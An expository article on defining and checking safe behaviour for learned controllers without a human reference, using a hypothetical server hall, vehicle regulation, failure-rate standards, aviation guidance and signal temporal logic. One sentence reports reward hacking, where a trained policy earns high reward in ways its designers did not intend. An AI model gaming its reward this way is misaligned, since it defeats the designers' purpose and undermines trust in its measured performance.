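# Specifying and Measuring Safe Behaviour for Learned Controllers Without a Human Reference

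## Learned controllers and what replaces comparison with people

A controller is the part of a system, such as a thermostat or autopilot, that reads sensors and chooses actions to steer a physical process. Control engineers call that process the plant, whether it is an aircraft, a chemical reactor or a room full of computers. Engineers traditionally wrote the controller's rule by hand, using a mathematical model of the plant. A learned controller gets its rule from training, in which software adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until the network's actions score well in trials. An engineer who inspects the network usually cannot tell why it picks one action over another.

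Before a learned controller operates anything dangerous, someone has to define safe behaviour and check whether the controller shows it. For self-driving cars, regulators use a skilled human driver as the standard. Many other control tasks have no skilled human operator to compare with, or have one whose performance is not worth copying.

### The feedback loop, the policy and the reward

A controller and the plant it controls form a feedback loop. In a hypothetical server hall cooled by a learned controller, a sensor measures the air temperature, and the controller uses the reading to choose an action, such as a fan speed and a flow of chilled water. The action changes the air temperature, which the sensor then measures again. Each action therefore affects what the controller observes next, and small errors can accumulate. If the controller cools slightly too little each minute, the air gets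 slightly hotter each minute and may reach temperatures that rarely occurred in training. Image classifiers do not have this problem, since a wrong label on one photograph does not affect the next.

A controller's policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) writes it as π : S → Dist(A), where S is the set of states, A the set of actions and Dist(A) the set of probability distributions over actions. Given a state, the policy returns a probability for each possible action, and many policies put all the probability on one. A policy of this form is memoryless, meaning that it depends only on the current state. Other policies also use earlier observations, which would help in the server hall, because a single reading of 26 °C does not show whether the air is warming or cooling.

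Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. After each action the training software computes a number, the reward, from a formula that the designers have chosen. For the server hall the formula might be

r = −e − 10 × max(0, T − 27),

where e is the energy in kilowatt-hours that the cooling used in the past minute and T is the air temperature. The network begins with more or less random actions. Over thousands of simulated days the software shifts its parameters towards actions that led to a higher expected total of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, in which γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes near rewards count for more than distant ones. Designers mostly do this in simulation, since random actions in a real plant are expensive or dangerous, and the policy then absorbs whatever the simulator gets wrong.

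The reward guides training but makes a poor safety limit. Under the formula above, one minute at 33 °C subtracts 60 points from the reward. Ignoring discounting, a policy that saves 61 kilowatt-hours by allowing that minute scores higher than one that prevents it. Raising the 10 to 1,000 would make this trade rarer but would not forbid it. Some methods count violations separately and hold the expected total below a threshold, but this still limits only an average. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, also point to reward hacking, where a policy collects a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. A high score therefore shows that training worked, but separate evidence is needed to show that the policy is safe.

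### Fixed after training, or still changing

In most learned controllers, the parameters stop changing when training ends, so the network that runs the plant is the one engineers tested. An adaptive controller keeps changing its parameters while in service and may later run a policy that nobody has tested.

The US aviation regulator, the FAA, makes the same distinction between "learned (static)" and "learning (dynamic)" AI in its AI safety roadmap, and wants separate assurance methods for each. Developers can assure static AI as part of system design and validation, according to a passage quoted in Urban Air Mobility News. *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, quotes the regulator's warning that learning systems "may adapt in a manner that degrades performance", which would weaken their initial safety profile.

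Two kinds of fixed controller are easily mistaken for adaptive ones. A network with memory responds differently to the same reading on different days because its recent history differs, but its parameters have not changed. An operator who retrains a controller every quarter and installs the new version is using a series of fixed controllers, each of which needs its own evidence. Even when a controller's parameters are fixed, the plant can age or gain new equipment.

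### What the human driver supplies in vehicle regulation

UN Regulation 157 governs automated lane keeping, in which the car takes over steering and speed on motorways. Some of its requirements are numerical. In the original text, reproduced by the legal research site Lexploria, a car at 60 km/h must stay at least 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres, behind the vehicle ahead. For conditions it does not specify, the regulation requires the system to limit risk at least as well as a "competent and careful" human driver could.

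That fallback gives a standard, at least in principle, for situations that no one listed in advance. It also spares the regulator from naming an acceptable number of crashes, since the level is relative to something society already tolerates. Finally, it separates crashes a good driver would have prevented, which count against the system, from those no driver could have prevented.

Applying the standard requires turning the imagined driver into equations, and Regulation 157 includes two models that do this. In the competent and careful driver model, the driver begins to perceive a cut-in when a car in the next lane strays more than 0.375 metres from the middle of that lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to move to the brake. If a collision is less than 2 seconds away, the driver brakes, reaching a deceleration of 7.6 m/s² after a further 0.6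 seconds. The Fuzzy Safety Model adjusts braking to the level of threat, from gentle deceleration up to 6 m/s².

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, compared the competent and careful driver model and the Fuzzy Safety Model with real drivers. They took 38 recorded near-crashes in which another car had cut in, and replaced the driver's braking with each model's. The competent and careful driver model generally braked later than the drivers had and crashed in three events where they had not. The Fuzzy Safety Model generally braked much earlier than the drivers, possibly because it is too sensitive to small sideways movements. Using only events in which the driver avoided a crash favours the humans somewhat, but the effect is probably small, since only three of the 685 events from which the sample came were crashes,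 although later filtering removed the milder events. A benchmark described as a careful driver can therefore fail to match how real people drive, though in driving, at least, researchers have recordings against which to check it.

Under the rules for fully driverless vehicles that a UN forum approved in June 2026, automated driving must still match or exceed a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The corresponding draft Regulation 185 is not yet in force. A United Nations notice (2026) gives governments six months from 30 July to object, and the draft fails only if more than a fifth of them do. A proposed guidance text, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats the driver as a "general concept" and would let manufacturers argue from a reference driver, from required behaviours,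 or from both. So even where a human standard is available, part of the argument may rest on a direct description of what the machine should do.

### Why there may be no human to compare with

Some learned controllers do tasks that no person does. In a server hall, for example, operators choose a target temperature and respond to alarms, but they do not reset every fan and valve once a minute, so there is no record of how well a careful person would do it. One could hire people to try it and measure their performance, but that would only show how well beginners do an artificial job.

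Other tasks run too fast for a person to do. The flight controller of a small drone adjusts its rotor speeds hundreds of times a second. The model driver in Regulation 157 takes 1.15 seconds to go from noticing a drifting car to touching the brake, and the flight controller makes hundreds of corrections in that time. A pilot with a remote control decides where the drone goes, but the flight controller keeps it balanced.

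People also do some tasks badly, such as keeping a long watch over a machine that almost never fails. The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, argues in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* that drivers grow less attentive as the automation improves, and calls people "notoriously ill-suited" to passive supervision. Imrie and colleagues also consider human decision-making infeasible for problems with very many variables or delayed consequences. Even if a human benchmark exists in such cases, it may be of little use, because a controller could beat it comfortably and still be dangerous.

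The last difficulty is that a single action often cannot be judged right or wrong on its own. A developer of a skin-cancer classifier can ask three experts to check the label on every image. Imrie and colleagues, whose AMLAS-RL method adapts an existing procedure for assuring machine learning to reinforcement learning, explain why a controller's actions cannot be checked in the same way. Usually nobody involved knows which actions are good in which states, which is why they are training a controller, and safety can be judged only over a sequence of steps. In the server hall, turning the fans down at 25 °C is sensible if they speed up again five minutes later and reckless if they do not, so an expert shown only that action could not assess it. This objection is narrower than the others because it rules out only the comparison of individual actions. Where people do perform the task, one can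 still compare a whole human run with a whole controller run.

Without a human reference, people still decide which outcomes count as harm and how much harm to accept, but there is no human performance to measure the controller against or to fall back on in situations that no one foresaw. *Defining required behaviour*, from the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, therefore makes it the first task to define how the system must behave to be sufficiently safe, beginning with its hazards.

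### The server hall in numbers

The hypothetical hall has two temperature limits, one strict and one that the controller may occasionally exceed. A runtime monitor, a small separate program, checks the temperature reading at regular intervals and can switch on backup cooling that does not depend on the learned controller.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Air temperature must never exceed | 32 °C |
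| Air temperature should stay at or below | 27 °C |
| Fastest warming with the cooling off | 0.5 °C per minute |
| Largest sensor error, in either direction | 0.5 °C |
| Time between the monitor's checks | 1 minute |
| Time from switching on the backup to the end of the rise | 4 minutes |

The limits apply to the air temperature, not the displayed reading, so a displayed 31.7 °C may already be a violation. The learned controller cannot warm the air faster than leaving the cooling off would, but the air may keep warming at that rate until the four minutes are over. All the values are made up, but real guidelines also use two tiers. TechTarget's *Data center temperature and humidity guidelines* explains that ASHRAE, the American society of heating and air-conditioning engineers, sets a recommended range for computer equipment and a wider allowable one. Electronics Cooling gives an allowable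 maximum of 32 °C for the class that includes most enterprise servers.

### Three substitutes

A formal specification defines acceptable behaviour precisely enough for a program to check a recorded run without asking anyone's opinion. Manganaris and colleagues describe a behaviour as a sequence of states, and a specification as a way to pick out the acceptable sequences with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". This suits controllers, whose single actions are hard to judge. For example, signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for measured quantities over time, can directly express "always at or below 32 °C". The approach depends on whoever writes the specification having thought of every hazard that matters and found measurable quantities that track it. A controller could satisfy the 32 °C formula while wearing out the compressors by switching them on and off every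 ten seconds, or while a rack far from the sensor overheats. In Regulation 157, the competent and careful driver covers gaps like these, but here they remain unless someone adds another formula.

The safety envelope is the set of states from which it is still possible to keep the system out of danger. Air at 31.9 °C is within the strict limit, but if the cooling has just stopped, it can pass 32 °C within 12 seconds, and the backup needs four minutes. The hall is then already outside the envelope, although no temperature so far has broken the limit. Engineers therefore calculate how early the backup must start and let the monitor start it. This method is attractive for neural networks because the calculation can assume that the learned controller always does the worst thing possible, so nobody needs to understand the network. The guarantee depends instead on physical assumptions. If the owner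 installs denser servers and the air now warms by 0.8 °C a minute, the guarantee lapses even though the software is unchanged. It also lapses if the backup does not start.

A statistical test estimates how often the controller violates its specification under stated conditions. Engineers run many trials, in simulation or on the real plant, count the violations and infer an upper limit on the underlying rate. They don't need to look inside the network, but they must assume that the trials resemble real operation. The choice of trials can change the result. In Imrie and colleagues' case study, a simulated delivery vehicle met its requirements from random starting points but missed two of them when it started close to an obstacle. In the server hall, a month of trials in January would reveal little about a July heatwave, and even a full year of trials would probably miss a fault that occurs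 once in ten years.

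## Choosing limits and an acceptable failure rate

Formulas, envelopes and statistical tests all need numbers, such as a limit of 32 °C or a failure rate of one violation in a hundred years. To choose them, engineers list the ways the system could cause harm and identify the physical quantity that determines each harm. They then set a limit on that quantity and decide how often the controller may break it.

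### Listing the hazards

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm if other circumstances are unfavourable. In the server hall, hot air around the racks is a hazard, and the harm is damaged equipment or interrupted service. HAZOP and STPA are common methods for finding hazards, and neither requires a human performer or inspection of the neural network's internals.

The British chemical industry developed HAZOP (hazard and operability study) in the 1960s. A team goes through the design part by part and combines each physical quantity with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". In the server hall, "no flow" in the chilled-water pipe might mean a pump has stopped, and "less flow" of air at one rack might mean someone has left a box in front of it. For each deviation, the team records the causes, the consequences and any existing protection.

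System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, begins with the losses people want to avoid and a diagram of what controls what. For each command, the analysts ask whether harm could follow if the controller fails to give it, gives it when it should not, gives it at the wrong time, or continues it for too long or stops it too soon. For example, slowing the fans is harmless on a quiet night but dangerous just after the servers take on a heavy job. The analysts then look for what could make the controller behave this way, such as a temperature sensor stuck at 24 °C.

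STPA suits learned controllers because it also finds harm that occurs while every component works as designed, such as the compressor worn out by constant restarts. HAZOP focuses more on physical deviations such as blocked pipes, so a team may want to use both. Neither method can show that the list of hazards is complete, and the team won't set limits for hazards it hasn't identified.

### From hazards to limits

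The limit for each hazard should apply to a quantity that a sensor can measure and that closely tracks the harm. Servers fail when their chips overheat, so air temperature is only a stand-in for chip temperature. A sensor by the door of a server hall may show 26 °C while a rack in the far corner takes in air at 33 °C. The hall therefore needs sensors where air enters the racks, or a lower limit at the door to allow for the difference.

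The limit itself comes from evidence about when harm sets in, such as manufacturers' ratings and failure records. Where harm sets in abruptly, as when servers shut themselves down, each crossing of the limit matters. Where damage builds up slowly, the total time above the limit matters more. The criteria for the hall might look like this:

| Hazard | Quantity | Limit | How often the controller may break it |
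|---|---|---|---|
| Servers shut down | Air temperature | 32 °C | Once in 100 years |
| Servers age faster | Air temperature | 27 °C | 1% of the hours in a year |
| Compressor wears out | Starts per hour | 6 | Once a year |

The hall's designers wanted the air never to exceed 32 °C, but no machine with pumps and a power supply can guarantee that. The strict limit on air temperature therefore now has a failure rate attached, and the designers have to decide how low that rate must be.

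When only money is at stake, the owner can calculate an acceptable failure rate. Suppose each shutdown costs €2 million and each tenfold reduction in how often shutdowns happen costs €100,000 a year. Going from one shutdown in 10 years to one in 100 cuts the expected loss from €200,000 a year to €20,000, which is worth the cost. Going to one in 1,000 years would save only another €18,000 a year, less than the reduction would cost. This reasoning works because the owner both pays for the protection and bears the loss. When a controller puts other people's lives at risk, engineers usually use published criteria.

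### Absolute rates in aviation and industry

The FAA's guidance on aircraft systems, AC 25.1309, grades failures by their consequences. A "catastrophic" failure, which would typically destroy the aircraft and kill most of those on board, should have an average probability of about 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour, equivalent to about one failure or fewer in 114,000 years of continuous flight. The limit is about 10⁻⁷ for "hazardous" failures, the next grade down, and 10⁻⁵ for "major" ones.

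The 10⁻⁹ figure comes from historical accident records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours. Aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions, a number they openly called arbitrary, and divided the rate among those conditions.

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels. Each level sets a maximum chance of failure per use for protective functions that have to act at most once a year, and a maximum rate of dangerous failures per hour for those that act more often or continuously.

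| Level | Chance of failure per use | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Absolute rates are useful mainly because engineers can set them before the system exists and divide them among its parts. In the server hall, one shutdown in 100 years is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. Suppose the learned controller loses control of the temperature once in two years and the backup fails to respond one time in 50. Multiplying these figures gives one occasion in 100 years when the air exceeds 32 °C. The backup then needs only level 1, and the learned controller's own target is loose enough for engineers to test, which they could hardly do with 10⁻⁹. The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. A stuck sensor that feeds both the controller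 and the monitor would make both fail at once.

Absolute rates are harder to apply to the policy itself. Both documents use their probabilities mainly for hardware that breaks at random, and handle design errors by requiring a stricter development process. A fixed policy does not wear out, but if it chooses badly in some unusual state, it will do so every time the plant enters that state, so the failure rate depends on how often that happens. Aircraft developers assign software a development assurance level from A, for catastrophic consequences, down to E. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers have shown that machine learning can fit conventional assurance only up to level C, and only for selected uses such as reading runway signs. Level C corresponds to major failures, two grades below catastrophic.

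### Minimum endogenous mortality

The railway standard EN 50126 describes a way to derive a limit from the risk to one person. It starts from endogenous mortality, which here means deaths from technical causes, such as transport, machinery and sport, and excludes illness. In developed countries the rate is lowest among children aged 5 to 15, and the standard puts it at 2 × 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year. A new system must not add noticeably to this rate, which the standard interprets as adding at most 10⁻⁵ deaths per person per year, a twentieth of the baseline. The usual explanation for the twentieth is that a person may be exposed to about twenty technical systems at once.

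To apply the rule to a controller, an engineer has to know how long people are exposed to it. A commuter who spends 500 hours a year on trains could accept 2 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour from the train controller. Someone who wears an automated insulin pump all year could accept only about 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.

The rule needs no record of how any person or machine performs the task, and it protects each individual, whereas a limit on total deaths could allow a few people to bear a high risk. But its baseline is dated, because in much of western Europe children of that age now die from all causes less often than the standard assumes for technical causes alone. The rule also counts only the deaths a system causes. An insulin controller that killed one user in 20,000 each year but saved five others would fail it, although most patients would be better off with the device.

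### Limits set by the body

For insulin dosing, medicine offers limits on the measured quantity itself. An automated system reads a glucose sensor every few minutes and adjusts a pump. An international panel of diabetes specialists agreed in 2019 on how much of the time glucose should spend in each range. For most adults with type 1 or type 2 diabetes, the targets are:

| Glucose, mg/dL | Glucose, mmol/L | Share of time |
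|---|---|---|
| 70 to 180 | 3.9 to 10.0 | More than 70% |
| Below 70 | Below 3.9 | Less than 4% |
| Below 54 | Below 3.0 | Less than 1% |
| Above 180 | Above 10.0 | Less than 25% |
| Above 250 | Above 13.9 | Less than 5% |

The targets allow much more time above the range than below it because low glucose can cause a seizure within hours, while moderately high glucose mostly does its damage over years. For older and frail patients, the panel asked for only 50% of time in range but lowered the limit on time below 70 mg/dL to 1%, because a fall or a faint is more dangerous for them.

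Limits like these are based on evidence about harm to the body, so they apply equally to a learned controller, a conventional one and a patient injecting insulin by hand. They also partly reflect what treatment can achieve, since a healthy person spends far more than 70% of the time in range. A share of time doesn't show how long each episode lasts. Over two weeks, 1% is about 3 hours and 20 minutes, which may do little harm if spread over many short dips but could kill if it all falls in a single night. A specification for an insulin controller therefore also needs a limit on the length of any one episode, and the same applies to the 1% allowance in the server hall.

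### No worse than the controller now in use

Many learned controllers replace an automatic one, so developers can require the new controller to be at least as safe as the old. EN 50126 also describes this principle, which French railway engineers call GAMAB, from the French for "overall at least as good". In the server hall, engineers could run each controller in a simulator with last year's weather and server load and compare the temperatures.

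Developers can use the old controller as a baseline, much as vehicle regulation uses a careful driver. They then don't have to agree on an acceptable number of deaths or shutdowns, and the comparison also covers problems that nobody listed. For example, if compressor repairs double after the new controller takes over, the comparison shows it even if no one had set a limit on compressor starts.

However, an old controller may have weaknesses that nobody wants to copy. Christensen and colleagues note that TCAS II, an automatic collision-avoidance system for aircraft, often raises false alarms and adds to pilots' workload. A successor that was merely no worse than TCAS II could raise just as many false alarms.

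The rate of rare failures is harder to estimate, because the old controller's record may contain none. Suppose the hall's old thermostat has run for six years without letting the air reach 32 °C. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as one exceedance every two years, which is 50 times the rate the owner chose. The new controller may also run the hall differently. If it saves energy by keeping the air at 26.5 °C instead of the thermostat's 23 °C, the air starts 3.5 °C closer to the limit when a pump stops, so the thermostat's record provides little evidence of how often the new controller would let the air reach 32 °C.

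These drawbacks suggest using the comparison alongside an absolute rate. The rate covers severe events that the old controller's record is too short to contain, and the comparison detects everyday deterioration.

### Whether a rate is still a human judgement

One can object that an absolute rate depends on human values just as much as a comparison with a careful driver does. People still had to decide that 10⁻⁹ was rare enough, choose children aged 5 to 15, and divide by twenty.

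The objection is right that an acceptable failure rate depends on values, since no measurement can show that one death per 100,000 people per year is acceptable and two are not. The aviation figure also partly reflects past human performance, because it started from the accident record of human-piloted aircraft.

To set an acceptable failure rate, people only have to decide how often they will accept the harm. Comparing a controller with a careful driver requires the same kind of judgement, that a careful driver's crashes are acceptable, and also a description of how careful drivers behave. Nobody can supply such a description for a task that no person does, but people can still set a rate. A rate also makes the judgement easier to dispute. Anyone who thinks 10⁻⁵ deaths a year is too many can propose another figure, whereas the model driver in UN Regulation 157 implies an acceptable number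 of crashes that the regulation does not state.

This answers the objection that a failure rate implicitly relies on a human reference, but it does not make the rate objective. An exact figure can look like a scientific result, and engineers who inherit it may forget that someone chose it. It also matters who chooses, because the owner of the server hall risks his own money, while passengers seldom have a say in the rate set for their safety.

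### What approval bodies ask for in late 2026

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has moved furthest towards specific rules for learned systems in aviation. It sorts these systems by how much they leave to people. According to its summary for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026), a Level 1 system assists a person, a Level 2 system acts automatically under human oversight, and a Level 3 system may operate with little or no human intervention in real time.

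EASA published its first proposed AI rules on 10 November 2025. They cover systems that assist people or work with them, so they exclude Level 3. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that public comments had closed in March and that the agency had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to individual areas of aviation. EASA's task description, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, bases this work on Issue 02 of its concept paper (2024), which covers only Levels 1 and 2.

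Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, published on 3 June 2026, adds reinforcement learning and Level 3, including operations in which the human user may be "remotely present, or not present" (EASA, 2026, announcing the draft). Comments closed on 12 August. The concept papers are non-binding guidance, but they show applicants what the agency is likely to expect.

The draft defines the policy's intended behaviour through requirements and a stated operating domain, the conditions under which the system is meant to work. Christensen and colleagues traced how the objectives of Issue 02 carry over. Under one, now numbered SU-LM-11, applicants must verify the trained model against its requirements. Two objectives replace the old one on generalisation, which is how well the model handles inputs it did not see in training. Applicants must now argue in advance that the model will generalise, and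 check this again afterwards.

Applicants therefore need requirements precise enough to check a policy against, which EASA concedes is difficult. In conventional development, engineers break down requirements for the whole aircraft into requirements for each component. The agency warns that the behaviour of a system that learns from data may be hard to describe fully in this way. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned essay on the opening chapters of Issue 03, the draft uses the operating domain as a "proxy" for the missing link between requirements and outputs. A developer who cannot trace an output to a written rule can at least show that it occurred under conditions the system was meant to handle. This is a weaker claim because a policy can still behave badly under those conditions.

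EASA holds that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations", which suggests that aviation's existing acceptable failure rates will stand. But according to the same essay, the agency may lower the required assurance level by one step if an applicant can show that a system makes flying safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. This partly answers the objection that absolute rates ignore the harm a system prevents.

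The industry standard that would supply detailed methods is unfinished. The European body EUROCAE and its American counterpart SAE are writing it together, as ED-324 and ARP6983. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, lists ED-324 as a draft due on 31 December 2026. A separate report on reinforcement learning, which is meant to identify what the standard leaves out, has a target date of 30 June 2027. Until these documents are finished, a company with a flight controller trained by reinforcement learning will have to work out much of its evidence with the regulator.

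ACAS X, the planned successor to TCAS II, is a favourable case because its developers can state the intended behaviour completely. They modelled encounters between aircraft mathematically and computed a score for every possible advisory in every state on a grid. The highest-scoring advisory counts as correct, so the resulting table serves as the specification. The table is too large for current aircraft computers, so Christensen and colleagues trained neural networks to reproduce two simplified versions of it. They compared the networks with the table at every grid point and found agreement at 99.65% of points for turning advisories and 97.77% for climbing and descending ones. A small extra table stores the correct answers for the remaining points, and the software consults it before the network. The combined system matches the specification at every grid point, which the researchers argue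 satisfies both the requirements objective and the later check on generalisation.

The match doesn't show that the table is right, and any mistake in the scores passes unchanged into the finished system. The match also covers only the grid points, and the software rounds real flight conditions to the nearest one. Most importantly, a developer needs the table of correct actions before training begins. Nobody has such a table for the server hall, so the requirements there have to specify acceptable temperatures over time and leave the choice of fan speed to the controller.

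## Writing the required behaviour as a formula

Before a program can check temperature readings against the requirement "the server hall should not stay hot for long", someone has to decide how hot is too hot, how long is too long, and whether a brief dip restarts the count. Engineers can then write these decisions unambiguously in temporal logic, a family of formal languages for statements about change over time.

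### Always, eventually and until

Linear temporal logic, which Manganaris and colleagues trace to work by Pnueli in 1977, starts from statements that are true or false at a given moment, such as "the pump is running". It joins them with "not", "and", "or" and "implies", and adds operators for time:

- "Always p" means that p is true now and at every later moment.
- "Eventually p" means that p is true now or at some later moment.
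- "p until q" means that q becomes true at some point and that p is true at every moment before then.

The order of the operators changes the meaning of the formula. "Always eventually the filter is clean" allows the filter to get dirty as long as it gets clean again each time. "Eventually always the filter is clean" means that from some point on it stays clean.

"Until" also differs from its everyday use. In English, "the backup runs until the air is cool" leaves open whether the air ever cools, and suggests that the backup then stops. In the logic, the air has to cool, and the backup may keep running. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied students and researchers who already knew the logic. According to a summary by Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, participants often misunderstood "eventually" and "until", and sometimes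 left out an "always" or added one by accident. They made many more of these mistakes when translating English into formulas than the reverse.

### Adding measurements and deadlines

Signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Ničković introduced in 2004, makes two changes that suit physical plants. Its basic statements are inequalities about measured quantities, such as T ≤ 32, and its operators can carry a time interval. "Eventually[0,30]" means at some moment in the next 30 minutes. An operator with no interval covers the rest of the run.

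Two requirements for the server hall then become:

- always (T ≤ 32)
- always (T > 27 implies eventually[0,30] (T ≤ 27))

The second formula limits each warm episode, which the 1% allowance does not do. STL has no operator for adding up time, so engineers have to check the 1% allowance separately. They also have to state the failure rate outside the formula, because a formula is true or false of a single run and "once in 100 years" limits how often runs may make it false.

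STL formulas also ignore causes. If the air reaches 33 °C, the first formula is false whether the controller made a mistake or the power company cut the supply. Ashton (2020), in *What criminal and civil law tells us about Safe RL techniques*, points out that laws often forbid causing a state rather than the state itself. The UK's financial regulator, for example, prohibits trading algorithms from contributing to a disorderly market, although markets can become disorderly without them. Checking such a rule requires a model of what would have happened if the algorithm had acted differently.

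Some requirements have no obvious quantity to measure. A temperature sensor gives a number to compare with 32, but no sensor reports that a robot's gripper is holding an object. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network to turn each camera image into a list of numbers, and measures its distance from the lists for reference images. In one example, the formula requires the image to stay within 0.409 of images of an empty gripper. It fails at the fourth frame, where the distance is 0.427 and the gripper has closed on an object. This approach lets engineers apply temporal logic to camera images, but the threshold depends on a second learned component, and closeness between images may not match the concept the engineers had in mind.

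### The robustness margin

A run that peaks at 31.9 °C and one that peaks at 25 °C both satisfy the 32 °C formula, though the first came much closer to breaking it. The robustness margin measures the difference. It is positive when a run satisfies a formula and negative when the run violates it, and engineers calculate it from the inside of the formula outwards:

| Formula | Margin at time t |
|---|---|
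| T ≤ c | c − T(t) |
| T ≥ c | T(t) − c |
| not p | The margin of p with its sign reversed |
| p and q | The smaller of the two margins |
| p or q | The larger of the two margins |
| always[a,b] p | The smallest margin of p from t + a to t + b |
| eventually[a,b] p | The largest margin of p from t + a to t + b |
| p until[a,b] q | For each moment from t + a to t + b, the smaller of q's margin then and p's smallest margin before then; of these values, the largest |

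The margin of "always p" is the minimum of p's margin over time, because a single violation makes the formula false. For "eventually p" it is the maximum, since p only has to hold once. The formula "p implies q" means "not p, or q", so its margin is the larger of q's margin and the negative of p's margin.

Suppose a sensor in the server hall records 26, 28, 31, 29 and 26 °C at ten-minute intervals. For "always at most 32", the calculation subtracts each reading from 32 and takes the smallest result. For the rule about returning to 27 °C, it subtracts each reading from 27, finds the largest result within the deadline from each reading, and takes the smallest of these across the run. The window includes the current reading, so the case where T is already at or below 27 needs no separate column.

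| Minute | Reading, °C | 32 − T | 27 − T | Largest 27 − T within 30 minutes | Largest 27 − T within 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 28 | 4 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 20 | 31 | 1 | −4 | 1 | 1 |
| 30 | 29 | 3 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| 40 | 26 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Margin of the whole formula | | 1 | | 1 | −1 |

The run satisfies both "always at most 32" and the 30-minute rule with a margin of 1. It fails the 20-minute rule at minute 10, because the readings from minute 10 to minute 30 are 28, 31 and 29, and the lowest is still 1 °C too warm. Some of the later windows run past the end of the recording, but they already include the 26 °C reading at minute 40, and further readings could only raise the maximum margin in each window.

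A margin of 1 means that every reading could be off by any amount under 1 °C without changing the verdict. The hall's sensor is never off by more than 0.5 °C, so both verdicts hold for the air itself at the five moments of measurement. The margin does not protect against errors in time. The air came back to 27 °C or below exactly 30 minutes after the first warm reading, so a recovery one reading later would have failed. Researchers have defined margins in units of time to cover such errors. When a formula joins different quantities with "and", the minimum may compare degrees with compressor starts, so engineers have to scale the quantities first.

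The exact temperature between readings is unknown. The air crossed 27 °C between minutes 0 and 10 and returned between minutes 30 and 40, so a single warm episode could have lasted from 20 to 40 minutes. At the hall's fastest warming rate of 0.5 °C per minute, the air could also have passed 32 °C two minutes after the reading of 31 °C, then cooled to 29 °C before the next reading. Checking every minute greatly reduces this uncertainty, since the air can then warm by at most 0.5 °C between readings.

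### From a formula to a training signal

A reward only ranks runs from better to worse, while a formula separates acceptable runs from unacceptable ones but gives the training software no measure of which of two failed attempts was closer. The robustness margin seems to provide both a ranking and a cutoff, and some researchers have used it directly as the reward. Engineers can also use it to find failures by searching for conditions that push it below zero.

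It has a defect as a reward, which Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) try to fix in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the reward depends only on the current state. But whether 29 °C is a problem under the 30-minute rule depends on when the air passed 27 °C, which the current reading doesn't show. The policy could take the whole history as its input, but this quickly becomes unmanageable for rules that cover long periods.

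A reward machine keeps only the part of the history needed to evaluate the formula. The software translates the formula into an automaton, a small machine with a fixed set of states, and adds clocks. In the server hall, a reading above 27 °C would start a clock and stop part of the reward. If the air returned to 27 °C within 30 minutes, that part would resume. Otherwise, it would be lost permanently. The policy receives the clock values along with the temperature, so it can choose a fan speed based on the time left. Readings close to a threshold count as partly above and partly below it, which rewards policies for keeping readings away from the threshold.

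Bozkurt and colleagues try to maximise the probability of satisfying the formula, not the average margin. Suppose one policy has a margin of 5 in 60% of runs and −1 in the rest, while another always has a margin of 1. The first has the higher average, 2.6, but breaks the rule in 40% of runs.

They also prove that a policy with the maximum expected total reward of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. The proof requires the policy to reach exactly that maximum under a particular way of discounting later rewards, but the experiments used a standard discount setting for simplicity. They covered five simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart and moving robot arms. When the formula required visiting two regions in order and staying within safe bounds, policies trained with reward machines soon satisfied it in all evaluation runs. Policies trained on the robustness margin came close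 on only one task, which involved a robot arm. When the formula also required returning to the centre within 30 steps of each visit, the reward-machine policies still succeeded in all or nearly all runs, while the others did much worse. This is good evidence that the method helps with deadlines, but each evaluation had only 100 runs, too few to catch most rare failures. The number of clocks is also limited, to 50 in these experiments, so a formula that creates many overlapping deadlines can use them all.

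### Requirements that conflict

During a heatwave, the controller may be unable to keep the air below 32 °C with only six compressor starts an hour. A formula that joins the two requirements with "and" is then false whatever the controller does, and this verdict does not favour the less harmful failure. Ashton expects the same problem wherever many laws apply at once, and suggests that the laws may need an order of priority.

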